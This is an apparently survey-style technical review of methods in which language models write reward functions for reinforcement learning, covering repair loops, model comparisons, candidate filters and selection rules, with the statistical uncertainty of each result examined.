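Hand-written shaping rewards have caused the same circling, as with the simulated cyclist. In the racing game Coast Runners, a boat kept circling to hit green blocks for extra reward instead of finishing the race (DeepMind, 2020).

### Luck in writing and luck in training

When a run fails, the cause may be a bad reward function or an unlucky training run. Let J be the final score and f the reward function that the model happened to write. The total variance then splits into two parts:

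Var(J) = Var(E[J | f]) + E[Var(J | f)]

The first part is how much average results differ between reward functions. The second is how much results vary with training when the reward function stays the same.

On DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues trained on a single reward function with ten seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. When they fixed the seed and trained on ten different reward functions, the standard deviation was 47.5 points.

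This comparison depends on which function and seed they held fixed, so they also trained with every combination of five reward functions and five seeds on four tasks. The next table gives the estimated shares of the variance, with 95% intervals in brackets. The remaining variance includes interactions, such as a reward function that works with some seeds and fails with others.

| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
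|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

On DoorKey-8×8, a given reward function either works or fails with nearly every seed. After a failed run, it is therefore better to ask the language model for a new reward function than to train again on the old one, which will almost certainly fail again.

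The other three rows support much weaker conclusions. With only five reward functions per task, the intervals are so wide that the choice of function could account for almost none of the variance or for more than half. The estimates suggest that this choice matters less for the two robots, in which case there would be less to gain from repairing the reward function.

### Diagnosis and repair

The repair procedure treats a generated reward as a program to debug. For a grid task it works as follows:

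1. PPO trains a new policy on the reward function for 500 episodes. If the success rate reaches 95%, the function goes straight to full training.
2. Otherwise a script checks for two warning signs. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning of reward hacking. If both the average reward and the success rate are below 0.1, the script warns that the shaping may be too weak.
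3. The model receives its own code, the results and any warnings, along with a fixed list of common mistakes. The list tells it not to add per-step bonuses, for example, and explains the action numbers. It then writes a new version.

After at most three rounds, a fresh policy trains for the full 3,000 episodes. If a function has used all three rounds, its last revision is not tested before full training, so a change for the worse would go undetected.

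On DoorKey-8×8 the procedure raised the success rate from 58.3% to 97.6%, with a standard deviation of only 3 points. On KeyCorridor the rate rose from 31.2% to 86.7%, but one of the ten seeds reached only 19% and another 50%.

The function with the bonus for carrying the key is an example of a successful repair. Its success rate in the trial runs rose from 29% to 67% and then to 78%, and full training on the last version reached 99%. That version drops the carrying bonus, raises the reward for opening the door from 0.25 to 0.3, and deducts 0.05 per step once the agent has stayed in one cell for more than 60 steps.

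It also records how far the agent has advanced in each room, which Wang and colleagues list as an improvement. But the code never uses this record to calculate the reward, so it doesn't affect training.

### Testing the repair procedure against its controls

The repair procedure gives the model more attempts than a single request does, allows the learner up to 4,500 episodes in total instead of 3,000, and includes more information in the prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore tested several alternatives. The table shows success rates in percent, with standard deviations where the paper gives them.

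| How the reward was obtained | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 |
| One request, 4,500 training episodes | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| Revision with results only | 68.6 ± 38.9 | 11.5 ± 10.1 |
| Revision with results and fixed list of mistakes | 87.6 ± 30.6 | 70.7 ± 42.9 |
| Full diagnosis and repair | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 86.7 ± 28.5 |
| Best of three separate requests | 92.3 | 60.1 |

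Longer training made no difference on DoorKey-8×8, as expected if a bad reward function fails with every seed. On KeyCorridor, longer training accounted for much of the gain.

Telling the model only that its results were poor and asking for a better reward function did not reliably help. On KeyCorridor, these revised rewards did no better than the plain task reward, which reached 11.7%. Adding the fixed list of mistakes raised the figure to 70.7%. The list is the same for every reward function, so most of the benefit came from general advice that doesn't depend on diagnosing any particular one.

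The warnings tailored to each trial run may add something, but the evidence is weak. On DoorKey-8×8, the full procedure scored 10 points higher than the fixed list, with an interval from about −2 to 30. Nearly all of that difference comes from one seed, which scored 1% with the fixed list and 100% with the full procedure. The other nine seeds averaged about 97% with the fixed list. The tailored warnings might have caused that one seed's improvement, or the model might have happened to write a better function the second time.

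Removing one detector at a time had mixed effects. Removing the detector for weak shaping lowered success on DoorKey-8×8 from 93% to 64%, but removing the one for reward hacking raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to false alarms.

These thresholds can easily produce false alarms. Suppose an agent trained on the repaired function described above has learned to pick up the key and open the door every time, but reaches the goal in only one attempt in ten. It collects 0.5 from the two bonuses and, on average, a little under 0.1 from the goal. Its average reward is above 0.5 and its success rate is below 20%, so the model receives a warning of reward hacking even though the agent has learned most of the task.

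But each of these tests used only three seeds, and success on KeyCorridor varied widely even when a change could have had no effect. The procedure's third detector, for stalled learning, requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never fire in a 500-episode trial. Yet success fell from 71% to 18% after removing it. In a separate test with up to five seeds, changing this detector's threshold appeared to raise success on KeyCorridor from 53% to 100%, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Since changes to an inactive detector can coincide with differences of around 50 points, the KeyCorridor tests cannot show whether the working detectors help or harm.

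The same noise affects the headline result for KeyCorridor. Wang and colleagues reran the full procedure with its standard settings as a baseline for other tests. Two of these reruns, with three seeds each, gave 71% and 40%. Two more, with up to five seeds, gave 53% and 55%. Averaging these with the original ten seeds gives roughly 67%, below the result with the fixed list of mistakes. The result for DoorKey-8×8 held up much better, with reruns between 93% and 100%.

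A simpler alternative to repair is to ask for three separate rewards and keep the one with the best trial run. If about 58% of rewards work on DoorKey-8×8 and the others fail completely, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.42³, or about 93%. The measured success rate was 92.3%, so the short trial seems to have been enough to identify a working reward on that task. The same rough calculation for KeyCorridor predicts 67%, slightly more than the 60.1% observed. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because separate candidates often share the same flaws. With ten seeds, they could not establish that repair was better than selection on either task, and on UnlockPickup both methods reached 24.3%.

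### Describing the interface properly

If a model misreads the interface because the prompt describes it too briefly, a fuller description should help. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues used a new prompt that explained all seven actions, the three numbers that describe each visible cell, and every field the reward function could rely on. The prompt also included advice on avoiding the three kinds of fault, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the description from that of the advice.

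When the first prompt included this information, repair no longer had a dependable advantage over a single request. Wang and colleagues compared the two for three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. A fuller first prompt therefore looks like the better choice, since it has to be written only once, while each round of repair requires training another policy.

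A shorter description can work better, though. In another test, Wang and colleagues removed the messages that report events in words, such as the agent picking something up. The model still received the agent's position and what it was carrying. This made almost no difference on DoorKey-8×8, but success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. After reading the code, they suggest that messages about irrelevant objects had led the model to write overly specific rewards. This is plausible, but the comparison used five seeds on the task where the placebo also produced large differences.

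### Small gains and false alarms on simulated robots

On Reacher, one generated reward produced a statistically significant rise in the success rate, from 65.0% to 77.0%, about the same as hand-written shaping. Repair did not improve on it, as expected if the first reward was already adequate. On FetchReach, the success rate was 12.8% with repaired rewards and 6.5% with the task reward, so the arm still missed its target in most attempts.

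The two locomotion tasks have no success condition. Their standard reward is already dense and based on forward speed, and the simulator's success field is always false. The repair script treated this as a success rate of zero. Because average returns were about 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5, the script reported reward hacking in every round. In response, the model removed parts of the reward that had been helping.

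Wang and colleagues then replaced this check with one that compares the average return in the first and second halves of the trial run and warns the model if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. The false warnings stopped, but the results hardly improved. On HalfCheetah, the new version reached an average return of 2,215, compared with 2,190 for a single generated reward without repair.

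On the hopper, it reached a return of 472 after 1,000 episodes of full training, about the same as the 453 reached with the standard reward in as many episodes. Training with the standard reward for another 600 episodes, as many as three trial runs would have used, raised the return to 882.

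## Different language models writing rewards for the same task

Most of the generated rewards in the last two sections came from small, cheap models (Claude Haiku 4.5 in the audit and gpt-4.1-nano in the repeated searches). A stronger model might write sounder rewards. Three experiments gave several models the same task, and their results support this idea only weakly. The choice of model sometimes changed how often a reward worked, but the prompt's contents mattered at least as much. When researchers kept only the best of many rewards, the differences between models nearly disappeared.

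A comparison of models has to separate the effect of the model from the effects of the information in the prompt, the number of rewards the model writes before someone picks the best, and the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between identical requests. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on a task for a robot hand. The table shows this experiment alongside the other two.

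| Experiment | Models | Prompt | Temperature | Rewards per model and task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | Five | Same for all models, in four versions | Not discussed in the comparison | 100 for each version of the prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | Three | Identical | 0.4 for Haiku; the other two ran in reasoning modes | Ten, each with up to three revisions |
| Cardenoso and Caarls | Six, plus one combination | Same task descriptions | 1 for writing rewards | 40 per run, over several runs |

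### A prompt for more than 70 variables

In Text2Touch, a four-fingered robot hand has to hold an object clear of its palm and turn it around three different axes, with the palm facing up or down. Each time the object reaches its target orientation, the simulator sets a new target a little further round, and the benchmark score is the number of targets reached.

Eureka's original prompt did not work for this simulator, which has more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's own examples. The models often made syntax errors or confused the variables' types. Field and colleagues therefore made two changes, one of which was to replace Eureka's generic function header with one that lists every variable and its type.

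Field and colleagues also changed how the reward handles success. Eureka adds a fixed bonus for success to whatever the generated code returns, but generated rewards differ greatly in scale, so the bonus's relative size can range from negligible to overwhelming. Field and colleagues instead passed the bonus to the model as a variable, along with a penalty for ending the attempt early, and had the model set the weights. Llama 3.1's best reward multiplied the bonus by 5, and o3-mini's multiplied it by 50.

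The simulator calculates the bonus from its own test of whether the object has reached the target, so the model doesn't have to define success and only chooses how much weight to give it.

Each model ran five searches with each version of the prompt. In each search, the model wrote four rewards per round for five rounds, and Field and colleagues trained a policy on each reward for 150 million steps. They then took the best reward from all five searches and trained five new policies on it for 8 billion steps each.

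| Reward written by | Code that ran | Solve rate, full prompt | Solve rate, no variable list | Best rotations per attempt, simulated | Average rotations, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 84% | 0% | 5.46 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76% | 31% | 0% | 5.48 | 1.28 |
| o3-mini | 92% | 28% | 0% | 5.38 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 16% | 16% | 5.26 | 1.37 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45% | 10% | 10% | 5.41 | not tested |
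| Human experts | – | – | – | 4.92 | 0.99 |

Without the adjustable bonus and penalty, the solve rate was 0% for every model. With them but without the variable list, only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, the two models with downloadable weights, ever solved the task. Adding the list put GPT-4o far ahead but made no difference to DeepSeek-R1 or Llama. A ranking of the models made with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

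A language model can also be good at writing code that runs without being good at writing effective rewards. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced runnable code more than 90% of the time, but their solve rates were far below GPT-4o's.

### Why the solve rates differ so much more than the best rewards

Field and colleagues define the solve rate as the share of attempts in which the policy scored above 1, meaning that it reached more than one target. GPT-4o's solve rate of 84% is higher than its share of runnable programs, so the two figures can't both be percentages of all the programs it wrote. The 84% is therefore not the share of GPT-4o's rewards that worked.

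The attempts are not independent either, because one good reward early in a search can lead to many good revisions, so the comparison between 84% and 28% is effectively based on five searches per model. GPT-4o may well be better at this task with this prompt, but luck in the early rounds could explain part of the gap.

The best rewards from each model, however, were almost equally good. Field and colleagues tested three more models with the full prompt, and the best results for all eight were between 5.26 and 5.49 rotations. We would expect this when picking the best of a hundred rewards. Suppose that 10% of one model's rewards work and 80% of another's, and that they work or fail independently. With four rewards each, the weaker model has a 34% chance of producing at least one that works, and the stronger model more than 99%. With a hundred each, both are practically certain to succeed.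 A better model would then save training runs without improving the final policy.

Field and colleagues acknowledge that the models still often wrote rewards that failed to train a policy to complete the task. They consider the computing time spent replacing these rewards a critical bottleneck.

### Results on real robots

The policies trained in simulation could use information that a real hand lacks, such as the exact position of the object. Field and colleagues therefore trained a student policy to imitate each one using only joint and touch readings. They ran the students, without further tuning, on a real hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The tests covered ten household objects, three axes and both palm directions, with up to 30 seconds per attempt.

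The policies trained on the three generated rewards all rotated the objects further on average than the policy trained on the human-written reward. The gain was 38% with DeepSeek-R1's reward, and that policy also kept the object in hand for 25.1 seconds on average, compared with 20.0 with the human-written reward. Beating this human-written reward is stronger evidence than beating a neglected baseline, because it came from the work that had set the best published results on this task, as did the training settings and the student's design.

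The advantage was uneven, though. GPT-4o's reward did worse than the human-written one in three of the six combinations of axis and palm direction, and the other two models' rewards each did worse in two. The comparison also covers only one selected reward per model, so it doesn't show how often a typical generated reward would transfer to hardware.

Simulated scores did not predict which generated reward would do best on the real hand. DeepSeek-R1's reward had the lowest simulated score of the three and the highest real one. In simulation, policies trained with generated rewards were faster than the policy trained with the human-designed reward but dropped the object sooner, while on the real hand they held it longer. Field and colleagues suspect that the simulator's rigid contacts give abrupt touch signals, whereas the real hand's soft fingertips let a fast policy detect a slip early and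 regrasp. Whatever the cause, a difference of a few per cent between simulated scores is a poor reason to choose one model's reward over another's for a real robot.

An earlier project, *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), used rewards written by GPT-4 to train policies for a real four-legged robot. The researchers observed that a policy can often raise its simulated score by straining the motors or moving unnaturally. A search that selects rewards by that score will therefore favour those without safety terms. To counter this, they added a safety instruction to the prompt, so that GPT-4 would balance safety against speed while writing the reward. Adding penalties by hand to the finished reward was another option, but a penalty with too much weight can make a robot so cautious that it hardly moves. For running at 2 metres per second, the instruction asks for smooth leg movements away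 from the joint limits, a level torso and a torso height of about 0.34 metres.

The system also used domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction during training so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulated and real robots. GPT-4 chose the range for each property. The table shows the average speed on a five-metre track.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) |
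|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 with safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| GPT-4 with safety instruction | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| GPT-4 with safety instruction | GPT-4's, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 |

The first two rows have the same writer and no randomisation, so the safety instruction is probably why the robot walked at all. But each row uses only one reward, so luck in writing it could also have contributed. With human-designed randomisation, the generated and human rewards did about equally well, so most of the system's lead over the human design seems to come from GPT-4's choice of randomisation rather than its reward.

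Ma and colleagues also had a robot hand rotate a cube for 20 seconds. The average policy turned it further than the human-designed one (4.67 radians against 3.24) but dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it.

### Three models with an identical prompt

Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the model. They gave Haiku 4.5, the larger Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the same full description of the grid world and the same advice on avoiding common faults. Each model wrote ten rewards for DoorKey-8×8 and ten for KeyCorridor, one for each training seed. Each reward then went through the diagnosis-and-repair procedure, so every repaired reward could be compared with its original. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations.

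| Model | Task | One request | After repair | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 ± 41.8 | 94.6 ± 6.3 | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 ± 28.1 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 ± 1.6 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 ± 44.3 | 46.5 ± 37.5 | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
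| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 ± 21.8 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 ± 39.9 | 77.9 ± 37.4 | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

Only Opus 5 on KeyCorridor has an interval that excludes zero, and even that result is weaker than it looks. Repair raised the success rate for four of the ten seeds and left the other six unchanged. If repair had no real effect, each of the four changes would have been as likely to go down as up. The probability that all four go in the same direction is

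2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even before correction. A correction is necessary because an apparent effect is more likely to arise by chance in six comparisons than in one. Holm's method, which Wang and colleagues used, multiplies the smallest of the six p-values by six, which gives 0.75. To pass the corrected test, at least eight of the ten seeds would have had to change, all in the same direction, which was hardly possible for Opus 5 because its first attempts were already good. Ten seeds were therefore too few to tell whether repair helps Opus 5.

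The same table allows a comparison between the models, although Wang and colleagues didn't test the differences and caution against a general ranking. On DoorKey-8×8, the averages for a single request are 79% for Haiku, 91% for Opus 5 and 99.5% for DeepSeek. The standard deviations are what one would get if two of Haiku's ten rewards, one of Opus 5's and none of DeepSeek's had failed almost completely. These results can't show that the models differ, because if two equally good models wrote ten rewards each and two of the twenty failed, both failures would come from the same model 47% of the time.

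KeyCorridor gives better evidence. With one request, Opus 5 was 32 points ahead of Haiku, or about two standard errors. After repair, the gap was 53 points, or about 4.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance even for the largest of several possible comparisons. Opus 5 seems to have written better rewards than Haiku on this task once it had feedback. But Opus 5 ran at a high-effort setting, so the extra reasoning may explain some of the gap.

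The prompt made a difference of similar size. On both tasks, Haiku's success rate for a single request was about 21 points higher with the full description and advice than with the much shorter prompt in the main experiment. Neither difference is statistically conclusive, but together they suggest trying a better prompt before concluding that a small model is too weak.

How often a model wrote valid code was again a poor guide to how good its rewards were. Haiku and Opus 5 had no attempts rejected, while DeepSeek had 29, mostly because its answers contained no function that the checking program could extract or its code imported a forbidden module. Yet DeepSeek's rewards did at least as well as Haiku's on both tasks. The price of the models hardly mattered at this scale. Wang and colleagues estimate that all 462 responses cost $9.49, or about two cents each.

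### Cheap and larger models in repeated searches

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt, their own search system, with two models each from the GPT-4.1 family (gpt-4.1-nano and the larger gpt-4.1-mini), the Gemini 2.5 family (gemini-2.5-flash-lite and the larger gemini-2.5-flash) and the Qwen3 family. Average runs remained poor, but for almost every model the best run beat the default human reward on four of the five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that cheap models can find rewards as good as those from larger models if the user repeats the search.

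LEARN-Opt uses the same model to write the candidate rewards and to build the analysers that choose among them, so the experiment can't show whether the larger models write better rewards. A larger model could write better candidates but build analysers that choose badly, or the reverse, and the final score can't be used to tell which happened.

One combination partly separates the two jobs, with gpt-4.1-nano writing the rewards and gpt-4.1-mini building the analysers. This was the only setup whose best reward beat the default on the humanoid, the hardest task for LEARN-Opt. A lucky run is a more plausible explanation than the better judge. When gpt-4.1-mini did both jobs, so that the judge was the same and the writer was larger, it failed on the humanoid. The humanoid results also hardly improved when gpt-4.1-nano's rewards were judged with a human-written measure. Luck is especially plausible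 because Eureka's best of ten on this task, also written by gpt-4.1-nano, had narrowly beaten the default too.

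## Which filters and selection rules help when the budget is equal

Testing a reward function usually means training a policy on it, which takes a lot of computation. Cardenoso and Caarls concluded from repeated searches that the average candidate fails, so a user has to train policies on many candidates that don't work. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to discard bad candidates early, or at least train less on them. Most of the resulting methods beat Eureka in the papers that introduced them, but each paper used its own tasks, models and amounts of training. When one group rebuilt six published methods and gave five of them the same number of training runs, most of the differences became small or uncertain.

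The table lists four filters in the order in which they act.

| Filter | When it acts | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | Before training | The simulator | Code that runs but teaches the wrong thing |
| Self-consistency screen (URDP) | Before training | Several candidates for one task | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Ranking of stored attempts (CARD) | Before training, once a policy exists | Recorded successes and failures | Bonuses that make it pay to put off success |
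| Adaptive training time (ORSO) | During training | A task score | Candidates that start slowly but end well |

### Code checks

A code check runs each program briefly before any policy trains on it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a program must parse, define a function of the expected form and avoid forbidden commands. It then has 60 seconds to run for one simulation step and return finite numbers of the right shape.

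The failure rate of generated programs depends on the model and the prompt. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured failure rates of 48% for Text2Reward, 17% for Eureka, 12% for its own system, CARD, and 6% for Yu and colleagues' template method. Text2Reward's own paper reported only about 10%. Sun and colleagues had to use a later version of GPT-4, and many of the failures they looked at involved undefined variables or code that ignored the required template.

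When a reward program crashes, CARD discards it and has the language model write a new one, up to ten times. It doesn't send back the error message, because the model may change the logic of the reward while fixing the error. Even on the cabinet drawer task, where 57% of CARD's programs failed, ten failures in a row would happen only about 0.4% of the time if failures are independent. Crashes are therefore a minor problem, and judging the programs that run is harder.

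### Comparing candidates with one another

A language model can write several rewards for the same task, and the terms they share may say something about how sure the model is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, built a filter on this idea. Their system, URDP, gives each reward term an uncertainty score:

U(term) = 1 − (number of candidates with a near-identical term) / (number of candidates)

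Two terms count as near-identical if the similarity of either their text or their meaning is above 0.95. If 14 of 16 drawer rewards penalise the distance to the handle, that term has an uncertainty of 0.125, while a term found in only one candidate has an uncertainty of about 0.94.

In URDP, the language model chooses the terms of each candidate reward function. URDP drops candidates that contain the same terms as others, to avoid testing the same idea twice. URDP then tunes the weights of the remaining candidates by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next weights to try. Each trial still requires training a policy.

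Yang and colleagues compared URDP with Eureka on 35 tasks, with DeepSeek-V3 writing the rewards. The table gives the average number of training runs each method needed to reach its best result. The scores come from a separate comparison in which both methods had the same number of runs. They are success rates, except in Isaac Gym, where a score of 1 matches the human reward.

| Tasks | Runs, Eureka | Runs, URDP | Score, human reward | Score, Eureka | Score, URDP |
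|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in Isaac Gym | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| 20 with two hands | 80.1 | 57.8 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 6 in ManiSkill2 | 98.7 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The paper's headline figure, that URDP needs 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka, gives each group of tasks the same weight. Weighting every task equally raises the figure to about 61%, because the saving was smallest in the largest group.

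The screen and the weight tuning seem to help in different ways. URDP reached similar scores without the screen but needed more training runs, while removing the separate tuning lowered its scores on all three groups. That drop fits Yang and colleagues' finding that performance got worse during Eureka's search on 23% of the Isaac Gym tasks. In three quarters of those cases, GPT-style revision had changed only the weights, and in one search the model kept returning to the same few settings.

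However, the uncertainty score is a doubtful test of quality. Terms that scored above 0.9 were often ones the human designers had not thought of, and removing them from a reward for a robot hand made the trained policy worse. Yang and colleagues therefore describe giving unusual candidates extra tuning instead of rejecting them (although the pseudocode divides the number of tuning steps by the uncertainty, which would give them fewer steps). Agreement among candidates doesn't guarantee that a term is correct either. If a prompt leads the model to misread an action number, as happened in the grid worlds, the model may make the same mistake in every candidate, and the faulty term will look very reliable.

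### Testing a new reward on old behaviour

CARD tests a reward on recorded behaviour. After training a first policy, it stores 100 attempts, some of which succeeded and some of which failed. When the model writes a revised reward, CARD calculates what each stored attempt would have earned under it. The reward is order-preserving if

lowest average reward per step among successes > highest average reward per step among failures

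In practice, Sun and colleagues relaxed this condition and required the ordering to be right in at least about 80% of cases. A reward that passes is used for training. If a reward fails, CARD skips the training run and gives the results of the comparison to the language model, which tries again.

Averaging reward per step matters because attempts often end on success, so successful attempts have fewer steps in which to collect reward. Suppose one robot grips the handle of a closed drawer for 200 steps without opening it and earns 0.2 per step, for a total of 40. Another opens the drawer in 40 steps and earns an average of 0.6 per step, for a total of 24. The success ranks higher by average reward but lower by total.

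But the learning algorithm maximises the discounted total reward, not the average per step, so this correction can hide a real fault. The grid-world reward that gave 0.02 for every step forward would pass CARD's test. A successful attempt of 50 steps, 30 of them forward, would earn about 0.6 in bonuses and 0.9 for the goal, or 0.03 per step, while walking in circles earns at most 0.02 per step. The agent still learned to circle, because circling earns more in the long run.

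Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robot-arm tasks, with GPT-4 writing the reward functions. CARD matched or beat the experts' rewards on ten of them. It used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Most of that saving comes from requesting fewer programs, not from the test. CARD asks for one program at a time and made three requests, while Sun and colleagues counted 96 for Eureka.

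The test can't screen the first reward, because no attempts exist yet. If the first policy never succeeds, there are no successes to rank either. CARD also returns its latest reward, not its best, so it has no safeguard against revisions that pass the test but lower success. A third round of revision lowered success considerably on two tasks, pressing a handle sideways and turning a tap.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a related test that needs no earlier policy. It checked whether each candidate gave a scripted expert a higher reward than a policy acting at random, and it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Almost any sensible-looking reward scores an expert above random actions, so a useful test would need harder comparisons, such as a fully opened drawer against one opened almost fully. CARD's stored failures are probably closer to this, since they come from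 a trained policy.

The comparison may be more useful as feedback than as a filter. On a door-unlocking task, GPT-4's first revision had no effect. After receiving feedback that successes should earn more than failures, it added a large bonus for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply.

### Shifting training time to promising candidates

If tests that take little compute can't separate good rewards from bad ones, another option is to start training on all of them and drop the ones that do badly. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must balance trying new machines to learn their payouts against returning to the best one so far to win money.

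ORSO works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a set of candidate rewards, and each candidate gets its own untrained policy.
2. A selection rule picks one candidate, and its policy trains for one hundredth of a normal training run.
3. ORSO measures that policy on the task score, updates its estimate for the candidate and picks again.
4. When the budget runs out, it returns the policy with the highest task score.

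The best selection rule tested, D³RB, estimates how far each candidate reward function has fallen short of the best result. It divides training so that the accumulated shortfall stays roughly equal across candidates. If one candidate falls short by 0.8 per turn and another by 0.1, the second gets about eight turns for each turn of the first. Bad candidates therefore lose training time gradually, and one unlucky turn doesn't eliminate a candidate.

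Zhang and colleagues compared ORSO with training every candidate fully, using the same total amount of training on six Isaac Gym tasks. At the largest budget, equal to 15 full runs, ORSO's task reward was 56% higher on average. ORSO on one GPU matched the human-written rewards about as quickly as full training of every candidate did on up to eight. Even crude selection rules, such as testing every candidate briefly and then training only the best one, clearly beat training them all fully.

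The choice of selection rule mattered more with many candidates. On the ant task, ORSO chose among 48 or 96 candidate rewards with the same training budget, equal to 15 normal runs. An even split among 96 candidates would give each policy only about 16% of a normal run. D³RB still found an effective reward. Greedier rules depended more on luck and on average did not beat the human reward, while more exploratory rules left too little training for the good candidates.

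ORSO can't succeed if no candidate in the set is good, although it can request a new set based on the results. It also needs a task score, which is hard to write for something like a pleasant gait. Early progress can also be misleading. The mathematical guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove for D³RB assumes that the same candidate is ahead in total reward at every point in training. A reward that is useless to an unskilled policy but excellent later violates this assumption, and *RHyVE* (2026) argues that the value of generated rewards often depends on the policy's competence.

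### Keeping more than the winner

After training, a search has to decide which rewards to build on. Eureka keeps only the best one. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) argues that this throws away rewards with useful parts, and instead divides the candidates into several groups, called islands. GPT-4 creates a new reward by changing one term of an existing reward or combining terms from two. The new reward joins its island if it scores at least as well as the island's average.

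The scores are Elo ratings, as used in chess, calculated from the choices of people who watch pairs of videos and pick the better behaviour. With 16 candidates in each of seven rounds, REvolve's best policies were rated 29 to 76 points higher than Eureka's on all three tasks (simulated driving, a running humanoid and a hand opening a door). Those gaps correspond to winning roughly 54% to 61% of direct comparisons. Each result comes from two seeds.

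*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges all the rewards in a tree, where each branch is a line of revisions. The search usually extends high-scoring branches but sometimes returns to less explored ones. The language model describes the idea behind each reward before writing the code, and rates how likely the finished reward is to produce an expert policy.

RF-Agent, a search method, outscored Eureka and an automated version of REvolve on seven Isaac Gym tasks when each method could try 80 rewards, but its relative advantage was much smaller with a stronger language model. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewards, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 on the scale where the human-written reward scores 1, compared with 0.63 for Eureka and 0.67 for REvolve. With the stronger GPT-4o, the averages were 2.68, 2.00 and 2.03.

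### Six methods with one writer and one learner

In the button-pressing run described earlier, eight valid rewards led to success rates from 0% to 89%, so the rule for selecting among them can greatly change the result. That run comes from BIRD, the framework behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. BIRD represents each method as a list of settings for the same loop, so two methods that share a step also share its code. The October 2026 study used BIRD to compare Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, R* and RDA. R* recombines parts of earlier rewards and refits their weights. RDA, presented in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), ranks candidates by a vision-language model's ratings.

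Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, so apart from CARD every method trained 40 policies. Most policies trained for a million steps. The 21 tasks came from four collections:

- ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World
- five standard MuJoCo tasks, mostly locomotion
- four tasks from Assistax, in which a robot helps a person, for example by scratching an itch
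- two humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench, walking and crawling

REvolve did best on three of the four collections, and RDA beat it on HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the results, and RF-Agent's large lead over Eureka did not reappear.

This doesn't prove that the earlier results were wrong. RF-Agent built its tree from only 40 rewards, compared with 80 or 512 in its own paper, and REvolve ran with three islands instead of 13 and with automatic scores instead of human ones. The rewards also came from Opus 5, a much stronger model. RF-Agent's advantage had already shrunk from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o, so it might be expected to shrink further here.

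CARD trained only four policies per search, a tenth as many as the other methods. It did worse, but by less than the researchers expected, which suggests that most of the extra candidates in a round add little. The result is weaker evidence about CARD's filter, because the ranking test in this version relied on Meta-World's own record of which attempts succeeded. On MuJoCo, the only other benchmark where CARD ran, the test let every reward through.

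### Thirty design choices, four clear benefits

A method is a bundle of decisions, and its success doesn't show which of them mattered. The BIRD researchers therefore tested 30 design choices separately. They switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied, on nine tasks with five seeds each, and divided the change in score by the normal spread of results on that task. Only four choices clearly helped:

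- Keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own candidate reward, instead of the final policy. Policies can get worse late in training, and this choice needs no task score.
- Giving the model a summary of the results as feedback.
- Ranking candidates by task success.
- Showing the model the last four turns of the conversation when it writes a new reward.

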